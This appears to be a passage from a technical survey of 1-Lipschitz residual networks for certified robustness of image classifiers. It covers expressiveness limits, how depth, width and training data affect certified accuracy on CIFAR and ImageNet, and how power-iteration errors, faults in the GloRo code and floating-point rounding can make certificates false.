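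If the steps are at most half as long as the limit allows, each matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a direction but not reverse it. Products of such matrices cannot approximate the 90-degree rotation of the plane. The rotation has determinant 1, so any product close to it must have a determinant close to 1. The determinant of a product is the product of all the matrices' eigenvalues. If it is at least 0.99, the differences between 1 and each eigenvalue add up to at most about 0.01. All the steps together then move a vector by at most about 1% of its length, whereas the rotation moves it by 141%.

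The same obstruction applies to implicit steps and exact gradient flows on convex quadratic potentials, because their matrices also have eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The explicit step avoids it by overshooting the minimum, which lets the network represent reflections and, by composing them, rotations.

The obstruction matters less when only one direction has to be preserved. Short steps include projections onto a line, and a series of projections onto lines that each turn slightly from the last can turn a vector through 90 degrees. The vector keeps 88% of its length with 10 projections and 99% with 100, but vectors perpendicular to the original one nearly vanish. This loss is acceptable in a network with a single linear score, which depends on only one direction, but not in a network whose output depends on both.

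### Size and training

Density does not guarantee that a network of practical size exists. The Stone–Weierstrass proof covers the input set with balls of radius ε/2. For CIFAR images and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, that takes at least 10^3072 balls, because each ball fits inside a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1. A particular classifier may need far fewer pieces than the proof uses. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) studies how the error depends on width, depth and a limit on the weight norms, for functions with a given degree of smoothness. It gives no size estimate for 1-Lipschitz residual designs, which it does not cover.

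Training may also struggle to find a network that the architecture can represent. Meunier and colleagues placed a convex potential layer after each layer of two orthogonal networks. This cannot reduce what the networks can represent, at least on bounded inputs, because a convex potential layer can be trained to leave its input unchanged. Yet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 fell from 62.5% to 53.0% for the network with skew orthogonal convolutions, and rose only from 61.4% to 61.7% for the one with Cayley layers.

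The choice of activation shows the same gap between theory and practice. A convex potential layer with tanh can compute x − 2 tanh(x), the kind of smooth zigzag that ReLU layers have trouble with. But when Meunier and colleagues replaced ReLU on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 63.1% to 42.2% with tanh and to 37.4% with the sigmoid. One possible reason is that the slope of tanh passes through ½ between 1 and 0, and at that slope a full-length step erases small differences. The N-activation has no such intermediate slopes, but it brought only small gains with convex potential layers on image benchmarks. Limited expressiveness is therefore probably not the main reason for these layers' low accuracy.

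### Several outputs

A two-class classifier needs only one score, whose sign gives the prediction. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal score as the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificate equals the true safe radius. By the density theorem, residual networks can approximate it as closely as desired.

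With more than two classes, the usual certificate requires the whole vector of scores to be 1-Lipschitz. The density proof does not extend to vectors, because taking maximums coordinate by coordinate can break the bound. For example, the functions (x, 0) and (0, x) are both 1-Lipschitz, but for positive x their maximum is (x, x), which changes √2 times as fast as x.

In principle, training a separate network for each class avoids the problem. Let each score be the signed distance to the boundary of that class's region, positive inside and negative outside. An image inside its class's region, at distance r from the boundary, has a score of r for that class and at most −r for every other class, so the margin is at least 2r. Each score is 1-Lipschitz, so the difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, and the certified radius is the full distance r. If each network is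 within δ of its target, the radius shrinks by at most δ.

The density theorem for single outputs therefore already covers certified classification with any number of classes, but it requires one network per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Practical classifiers share almost all their layers between classes, so the theorem leaves open what they can represent. Meunier and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was difficult to know which functions convex potential layers can approximate, "even in the linear case". The polar decomposition resolves the linear case. For nonlinear maps with several outputs, there appears to be no published theorem as of late 2026 on whether stacks of residual layers, each 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz map on a bounded set.

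## How depth, width and data affect certified accuracy

Larger networks usually certify more images, but in most designs the gains are small and soon level off. On the CIFAR datasets, extra training images have helped more than extra layers or channels. Certified accuracies in this section are for a radius of 36/255 unless another is given.

### Convex potential networks

Meunier and colleagues increased depth and width together in their four convex potential networks. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

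| Network | Convolutional layers | Channels | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 20 | 45 | 75.6% | 62.3% | 32.2% | 22 |
| CPL-M | 30 | 60 | 76.8% | 63.3% | 32.5% | 40 |
| CPL-L | 90 | 60 | 77.7% | 63.9% | 32.9% | 93 |
| CPL-XL | 120 | 70 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% | 163 |

The largest network takes more than seven times as long to train per epoch as the smallest, and its certified accuracy is 2.1 points higher at 36/255 and 0.8 points higher at 108/255. The gain on CIFAR-100 was larger, from 29.9% to 33.4%. Cutting the batch size from 256 images to 64 raised the smallest network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points, about as much as going from CPL-L to CPL-XL.

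To test depth alone, they trained networks with 100 to 1,000 convolutional layers and no batch normalization, dropout or gradient clipping. All of the networks trained, although the deepest took a few epochs to start improving, but the extra layers did not increase accuracy. This is weak evidence about certified accuracy, because they measured only clean accuracy and used only 30 channels per layer, fewer than in CPL-S.

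For SLL, a larger network gains about two points in the corrected results. The LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues quotes the corrected 64.8% for the largest network on CIFAR-10. The earlier LiResNet paper by Hu and colleagues quotes the original 65.8%, which makes the gain look about 50% larger.

### LiResNet

Hu and colleagues varied the depth and width of LiResNet separately. With 256 channels, certified accuracy changed with depth as follows:

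| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 66.3% | 37.8% | 30.3% |
| 18 | 66.6% | 38.0% | 30.6% |
| 24 | 66.8% | 38.2% | 30.7% |
| 30 | 66.9% | 38.4% | 30.6% |
| 36 | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.4% |

With 12 blocks, it changed with width as follows:

| Dataset | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels | 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
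| CIFAR-100 | 36.5% | 37.5% | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.7% | 29.8% | 30.0% | 30.6% |

Using six times as many blocks raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points, and most of that gain came from the first 12 extra blocks. Extra width still helped at 512 channels, but doubling the width quadruples the number of weights in each block. Starting from 12 blocks and 256 channels, either tripling the depth or doubling the width added 0.6 points, so neither is clearly the better choice there.

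The network with 12 blocks and 256 channels appears in both tables, with accuracies of 30.3% and 30.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the slight decline on Tiny-ImageNet after 24 blocks, may therefore be noise. The paper's comparison with transformers lists the same network at 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100. These figures match those of the 512-channel network, so the 256-channel label is probably wrong.

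### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. Each LipNeXt block has two square weight matrices, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width. This makes it possible to compare widening and deepening at equal size:

| Parameters | Width, at 32 blocks | Certified at 1 | Blocks, at width 2,048 | Certified at 1 |
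|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Each time the parameters are doubled by widening the network, certified accuracy rises by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Deepening the network works about as well up to 32 blocks, helps less between 32 and 64, and adds nothing after 64.

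A third series keeps the network at a billion parameters and changes its shape:

| Blocks | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

The best depth is 32 blocks, but the network's shape makes little difference. The last network in this table is also the deepest in the previous one, but its certified accuracy is 28.9% here and 26.8% there, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, certified accuracy rises by two points from 64 to 128 blocks instead of peaking at 64. In either case, the network with 32 wider blocks certifies more images with the same number of parameters.

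LipNeXt may keep improving here because the 400 classes together have about half a million training images, roughly ten times as many as CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt's parameters from 64 million to 256 million raised certified accuracy only from 71.2% to 73.2%.

### Equal training time

In the comparison described earlier, Prach and colleagues trained each type of layer for 24 hours, which favours the convex potential layer because it is fast. This layer, the only residual one of the four shown there, came second to SOC on both CIFAR datasets, third on Tiny-ImageNet and first on Imagenette.

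On CIFAR-10, the top three of these layers differed by only 1.7 points at most, although they control the Lipschitz constant in very different ways. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, take such similar results as a sign of a more fundamental barrier that gradual improvements to the layers would not remove.

### Loose bounds, shrinking gradients or too little capacity?

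Loose Lipschitz bounds explain part of the plateau. Meunier and colleagues found that enlarging convex potential networks raised accuracy under attack more than certified accuracy, so the certificates probably became looser as the networks grew. In LiResNet, small errors in the blocks' bounds may compound with depth, as the follow-up paper suggested. But the Lipschitz constants of LipNeXt's weight matrices are known up to rounding error, and its gains on CIFAR-10 were also small.

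Shrinking gradients may explain why deep plain networks fail to train, but they are less likely to explain the plateau in the newer designs. Convex potential networks could be trained with 1,000 layers, and LipNeXt with 128 blocks. In their comparison, Prach and colleagues also found no sign of vanishing gradients in layers that can contract distances.

Too little capacity seemed a more promising explanation. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth decision boundary requires d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the number of input dimensions (3,072 for CIFAR images). LiResNet's difficulty in fitting its training images also suggested too little capacity. Prach and Lampert had written in their earlier work on activation functions that fitting the training data generally seemed harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalizing.

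In later experiments, however, Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional network with convex potential layers and a fully connected network with AOL layers to fit the CIFAR-10 training set as robustly as possible. They required large margins, left the training images undistorted and trained for 3,000 epochs. Both networks fitted the training set robustly, and the fully connected one certified almost every training image even at a radius of 1, but both did much worse on test images.

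These networks therefore had enough capacity for the 50,000 training images, Lipschitz bounds tight enough to certify them, and gradients strong enough for the networks to learn them, but they did not generalize. Prach and Lampert add that larger networks would still help with a much larger training set.

The two findings are compatible because most certified networks train on randomly cropped, flipped or otherwise distorted images. This augmentation makes the training set harder to memorize. In another experiment by Prach and Lampert, which kept only 16 numbers' worth of information from each image, a 1-Lipschitz network certified 97% of the training images without augmentation and 64% with it. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced EMMA with a stricter loss that always requires the full radius. LiResNet then underfit unless they weakened the augmentation or reduced the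 training radius, and those changes could cause overfitting.

### How much more data helps

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data by training on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They scaled the number of epochs inversely with the number of images, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. More computation without more data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

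Experiments on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, suggest that the full curve of certified accuracy against the amount of training data is S-shaped. With very little data, certified accuracy stays near the level of random guessing. It then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, and flattens as it approaches 100%. After long training, convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well, whereas convolutional networks have a large advantage in ordinary image classification.

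At five points per doubling of the training set, raising certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 90% would take five doublings, or 1.6 million labelled photographs. The real number would probably be higher because the gain shrinks as the training set grows.

### Generated images

Hu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on each dataset's training images, generated a million new labeled images, and filled half of every training batch with them. This raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 3.2 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 3.0 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR gains were larger than those from widening LiResNet from 64 to 512 channels on either dataset.

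Going from 50,000 images to 1.05 million is more than four doublings, which would add about 22 points if generated images were as useful as real ones. The much smaller gain is not surprising, because the diffusion model was trained only on the same 50,000 images. The number of epochs and the size of the network also limited how much the new images could improve LiResNet. Better generated images have since brought larger gains. Brau and colleagues cite improvements of up to eight points and report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images.

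LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 show how network size and data interact:

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

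Without generated images, the larger network was better at the smallest radius but worse at the other two. Hu and colleagues report that enlarging LipNeXt raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy. They attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones.

Generated images reversed the effect. They raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255. With them, doubling the parameters again improved the results at every radius. On CIFAR-100, the generated images added 7.1 points at the smallest radius and 5.3 at the largest.

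However, generated data may not be enough to solve the problem. Brau and colleagues describe the best CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, which used 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. A fitted trend predicts that reaching the trend's plateau of about 90% would take around 10^30 operations, a billion times as many. That network is not certified, and its attacks limit the change to each pixel instead of the l2 length, so these numbers do not apply directly to Lipschitz networks.

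### Why robustness needs more data

Prach and Lampert prove that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an accurate one. They construct examples with d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1, and a hidden rule assigns each combination of them a label of 1 or −1. The last coordinate is the label times a small number δ.

A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs and needs no training. But a perturbation of length δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier must compute the label from the other coordinates. A perfect one exists, since rounding each of those coordinates to 1 or −1 and applying the hidden rule gives the right label under any perturbation shorter than 1.

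The rule is hard to find. If it is random, the training examples give no information about combinations missing from the training set. With 50,000 examples and d = 23, there are about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, the classifier can do no better than chance once the last coordinate is gone, so its average accuracy under attack is at most 50.6%, whatever the training method. Each further coordinate doubles the number of combinations, so the data required grows exponentially with d.

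Real images are not random in this way, so Prach and Lampert looked for similar features in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained ordinary networks on images that kept only some of the 3,072 components:

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
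| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049 to 3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% |

The first 16 components contain most of the variation, but a network can use them to memorize the training set, with at least 99% training accuracy, and still misclassify most test images. The many faint components at the other end generalize well. In the last row, which combines the two kinds, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 35% robust accuracy.

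This partly resembles the constructed example, where the easily learned feature is too small to survive a perturbation. Here, though, the components in the middle are both large enough for a robust classifier to use and informative enough to generalize. Without such features, certified networks could not reach 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

Small features also help explain why clean accuracy falls when networks are trained for higher certified accuracy. Suppose two classes differ only along one direction, with value δ for one class and −δ for the other. A network can use that direction to classify the images correctly, but it cannot certify a radius greater than δ, because a perturbation of length δ can make the two classes identical. Training for a large radius therefore discourages the network from using small features, which lowers its accuracy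 on images that only those features could classify.

The training loss determines where a network ends up on this trade-off. Prach and Lampert built one architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. That clean accuracy is close to that of ordinary convolutional networks, so the 1-Lipschitz architecture does not by itself prevent high clean accuracy.

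Most losses have a setting that controls the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. The margin does this in the loss that Meunier and colleagues used. Brau and colleagues describe a second setting, the temperature, which divides the scores before they enter the loss. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. GloRo and EMMA instead include the target radius directly in the loss. For LiResNet, Hu and colleagues raised this radius during training from 0.1 to 2 times the test radius. For LipNeXt on ImageNet, the maximum training radius was 1.5 times the test radius.

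Because of this trade-off, a comparison at one radius can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, the largest convex potential network and the large AOL network have almost the same certified accuracy at 36/255 (64.4% and 64.0%). The convex potential network leads by 6.9 points in clean accuracy, but AOL leads by 16 points at 108/255. At that radius, AOL also beats the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained without generated images (49.0% against 43.3%), although AOL's clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower. These differences reflect the choice of loss as well as the design of the layers.

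The trade-off between accuracy and robustness need not be permanent. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that images from different classes in many standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both correct and robust on every image. People also recognize the objects in these images despite small perturbations. When LipNeXt was trained on generated images, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its certified accuracy at every radius both rose.

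## When the computed bound is wrong

A certificate holds only if the computed Lipschitz bound is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant of the network as implemented. A proof that a design is 1-Lipschitz usually assumes exact spectral norms and exact arithmetic. Real code has neither, so a network with a 1-Lipschitz design can still map some pairs of inputs to outputs that are farther apart than the inputs were.

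### Power iteration errs on the unsafe side

The spectral norm of W is the largest value of ‖Wu‖ over all vectors u of length 1. Power iteration evaluates ‖Wu‖ at a sequence of such vectors, so its estimate can never exceed the true norm. If it stops too early, the bound is too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) measured the error on random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. On average, the estimate was too low by 3.27% after 10 iterations and by 0.14% after 100.

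As noted earlier, an estimate that is 1% too low lets a convex potential layer stretch some differences by about 4%. The step becomes about 2.04/‖W‖², so where the ReLUs are active, the layer multiplies differences along its most stretched direction by 1 − 2.04 = −1.04. If all 120 convolutional layers in the largest network of Meunier and colleagues stretched the same difference in this way, the errors would compound:

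| Norm too low by | Stretch per layer | Stretch over 120 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.27% | 1.14 | About 5 million |
| 1% | 1.04 | 119 |
| 0.14% | 1.006 | About 2 |

These are worst cases, which occur only if every layer stretches the same direction most, the relevant ReLUs stay active throughout, and no other layer shrinks the difference. Meunier and colleagues also start their 100 test iterations from a vector refined during training, so their estimates are probably better than those for random matrices.

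Running the iteration until the estimate stops changing reduces the error further but does not prove convergence. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and the iteration starts near (0.001, 1). The first two estimates are both about 1.00 and differ by only 0.002%, but the true norm is 2. Repeating the iteration from several random starting vectors makes this failure less likely.

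Linear residual blocks are less sensitive to errors in the estimate of ‖I + W‖, because the estimate affects only the constant that the certifier reports, not what the network computes. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 12 blocks, the certified radii are about 13% too large, and a better estimate corrects them.

Correcting the norm in a convex potential layer changes the layer's step and therefore the network's scores. The alternative is to keep the step h and bound the layer's Lipschitz constant by the larger of 1 and h‖W‖² − 1. This requires an upper bound on ‖W‖, which power iteration cannot provide.

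### Gram iteration bounds the norm from above

Three of the researchers who introduced the convex potential layer later helped develop Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with M₀ = W and repeatedly computes

Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ.

After k steps,

‖W‖ ≤ ‖Mₖ‖_F^(1/2^k),

where ‖M‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The spectral norm of MᵀM is ‖M‖², so k steps raise the norm of W to the power 2^k, and the root at the end undoes this. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value. Each step squares the singular values, which makes the largest one dominate the sum. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the bounds after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 2.236, 2.031, 2.001 and 2.000002.

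The entries can quickly become too large for the number format, so the code divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm and restores these factors at the end. Without restoring them, the result would no longer be an upper bound.

Each Gram step multiplies two matrices, so its computation time grows with the cube of the width, compared with the square for a power iteration step. But Gram iteration needs far fewer steps. On the random matrices, 10 Gram steps took 1.8 milliseconds and gave a bound 0.0007% too high, while 100 power iterations took 10.3 milliseconds.

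Convergence is slower when many singular values are equal, as in a nearly orthogonal layer. With 1,000 equal singular values, the bound is still 0.34% too high after 10 steps, and each further step only halves the error. The overestimate is still a valid upper bound, and over 12 layers it reduces the certified radius by only about 4%.

Delattre and colleagues bound the norm of a convolution that wraps around at the edges by applying Gram iteration to the small matrix at each frequency and taking the largest result. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead, and the norm of the zero-padded convolution can exceed that of the wrapped one. For one layer of an ImageNet ResNet, their method gave 4.39, while power iteration with zero padding gave 4.41. Power iteration cannot overestimate the norm, so 4.39 was too low to be an upper bound.

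A slightly larger grid solves this problem. For a 3 by 3 kernel, adding one row and one column of zeros to the image keeps opposite edges from mixing. The zero-padded convolution is then a cropped version of the wrapped convolution on the larger grid, so its norm is at most that of the wrapped convolution.

### Constructions that need no norm estimate

Several designs avoid estimating a spectral norm, but each has its own source of error:

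| Construction | What the code computes | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | A matrix inverse | Rounding |
| CHORD | A Cholesky factor | Rounding |
| BRO | The inverse of VᵀV | Rounding |
| AOL and SLL | Row sums | Rounding |
| Skew orthogonal convolutions | A matrix exponential series | Omitted terms |
| LOT | An inverse square root, by iteration | Stopping too early |
| LipNeXt | Updates to an orthogonal matrix | Drift between corrections |

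The Cayley transform is less sensitive to rounding than CHORD and BRO. It inverts I − A, where A is skew-symmetric. All the singular values of I − A are at least 1, so the inverse cannot magnify errors. In CHORD and BRO, small rounding errors can noticeably reduce orthogonality if the rows or columns being orthogonalized are almost linearly dependent.

BRONet also uses a penalty for some convolutions, so its certificate still needs estimates of their norms. Even when the formula is correct, the code can be wrong, as it was in the original SLL implementation.

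### Faults in the GloRo code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in the code published with GloRo, the training method that LiResNet uses.

The most serious fault was in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but when the weights are tiny, the added number can be larger than the length. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code estimated a norm of about 0.0000094 instead of 0.00001.

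Tobler and colleagues exploited this fault in an ordinary MNIST network by repeatedly halving the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubling those in its last layer. The changes cancel, so the network remained just as vulnerable, but the computed Lipschitz constants became far too small. The code then gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

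The second fault was that, when computing the score for abstaining, the code left out every class tied for the highest score instead of only the winner. If all the scores were equal, no class remained to compare with the winner, and the code certified the prediction at any radius. An input with equal scores lies exactly on a decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small change can alter the prediction. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by searching for an image whose scores are all zero.

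The third fault came from the limited range of floating-point numbers. With extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz constant rounded to zero, and the code again certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues demonstrated these faults on networks without skip connections. The tie fault would affect residual networks in the same way, because it occurs after the network has computed its scores. A Lipschitz product can also round to zero in any architecture if its factors are small enough.

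Some types of layer are more vulnerable to the power iteration fault than others. A linear residual block with small weights avoids it because the block's norm is close to 1. An attacker could still trigger the fault by choosing W close to −I, which makes I + W tiny, or by targeting a layer outside the residual blocks. A convex potential layer would be more vulnerable if its code normalized vectors in the same way. Shrinking its weights and biases together doesn't change the layer's output in exact arithmetic, so the weights can become tiny without affecting accuracy. With the single weight of 0.00001, the underestimated norm would let the layer stretch distances by about 25%.

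### The verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues also wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output, no perturbation within the given radius can change the prediction. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including the two behind Gram iteration.

The program removes all three faults. It uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers and bounds the error whenever it shortens a fraction. It computes the norms by Gram iteration and does not certify ties.

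The verified bounds are almost as tight as the unverified ones. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, the new program certified 95.74% of the test outputs at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original code. Exact arithmetic is slow, however. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but certifying each output then took only about 8 milliseconds.

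The certifier supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. In principle, it could handle a fully connected linear residual block followed by ReLU, because I + W is a single matrix. It does not support the convolutions and MinMax activations of LiResNet, or the nonlinear branches of convex potential layers and SLL.

### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but in practice the network rounds after almost every operation. Two almost identical inputs can round to outputs a fixed distance apart, so the rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant in the strict sense.

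*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding can produce adversarial examples inside certified radii, including radii from exact formulas for linear classifiers. It proposes defending against this with interval arithmetic, which replaces each computed number with a range that contains the exact value.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to absorb these errors and found that they are not. Murray found counterexamples to certificates from the verified program, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around ordinary test images found none at the usual radii.

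An attacker who controls the weights can use rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, then cancelled its effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, this barely changes the scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, subtracting such large numbers leaves large rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were false. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

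To prevent this, Murray requires

margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where L is a Lipschitz bound for the difference between the two scores. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every image within distance ε.

The stricter test reduced certified accuracy only slightly on MNIST, from 95.40% to 95.17%, but by more than half on CIFAR-10, from 35.95% to 16.96%. Comparing the network with a 64-bit run before deployment gave tighter error bounds and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proved bound on its rounding error, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from hours to 19.5 seconds.

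Murray does not yet cover residual connections, but expects each to add only one term to the error bound. In a network with 1-Lipschitz layers, each layer adds its own rounding error but does not amplify errors from earlier layers, so the errors add up instead of multiplying.

### Low-precision training

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, which keeps about two or three decimal digits. Rounding a weight matrix to this format can make it slightly non-orthogonal. For example, a 30-degree rotation contains the entry 0.8660, which becomes 0.8672 in bfloat16, so the rounded matrix stretches distances by 0.1%.

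A LipNeXt block uses three orthogonal multiplications, so a network with 32 blocks has 96. If each stretched the difference between two inputs by 0.1%, together they would stretch it by about 10%. Restoring orthogonality after each training epoch removes earlier drift, but not errors from later updates or from converting the weights to lower precision.

Murray's method could not certify such a network if every operation used bfloat16. It requires the number of inputs to a layer times the relative rounding error to be well below 1. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this product is 16 in bfloat16 and about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic. Many processors sum low-precision products in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the real errors smaller, but Murray leaves this case to future work.

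### Checks after training

Brau and colleagues define certifiability in terms of a computation on the deployed model. For a residual network, that computation would have to include several checks:

1. Fix the weights, step lengths and number formats before calculating the bound. Any later conversion or compression requires a new calculation.
2. Bound every layer's norm from above, using the padding that the network actually uses. For an orthogonal matrix W, one can compute δ = ‖WᵀW − I‖_F, which guarantees a norm of at most √(1 + δ).
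3. Include the input scaling, pooling and final layer in the total, and round the product upwards.
4. Reject ties, and subtract a bound on the network's own rounding errors from each margin.
5. Attack the deployed network within its certified radii. A single success proves that something is wrong, while a failed attack proves nothing.
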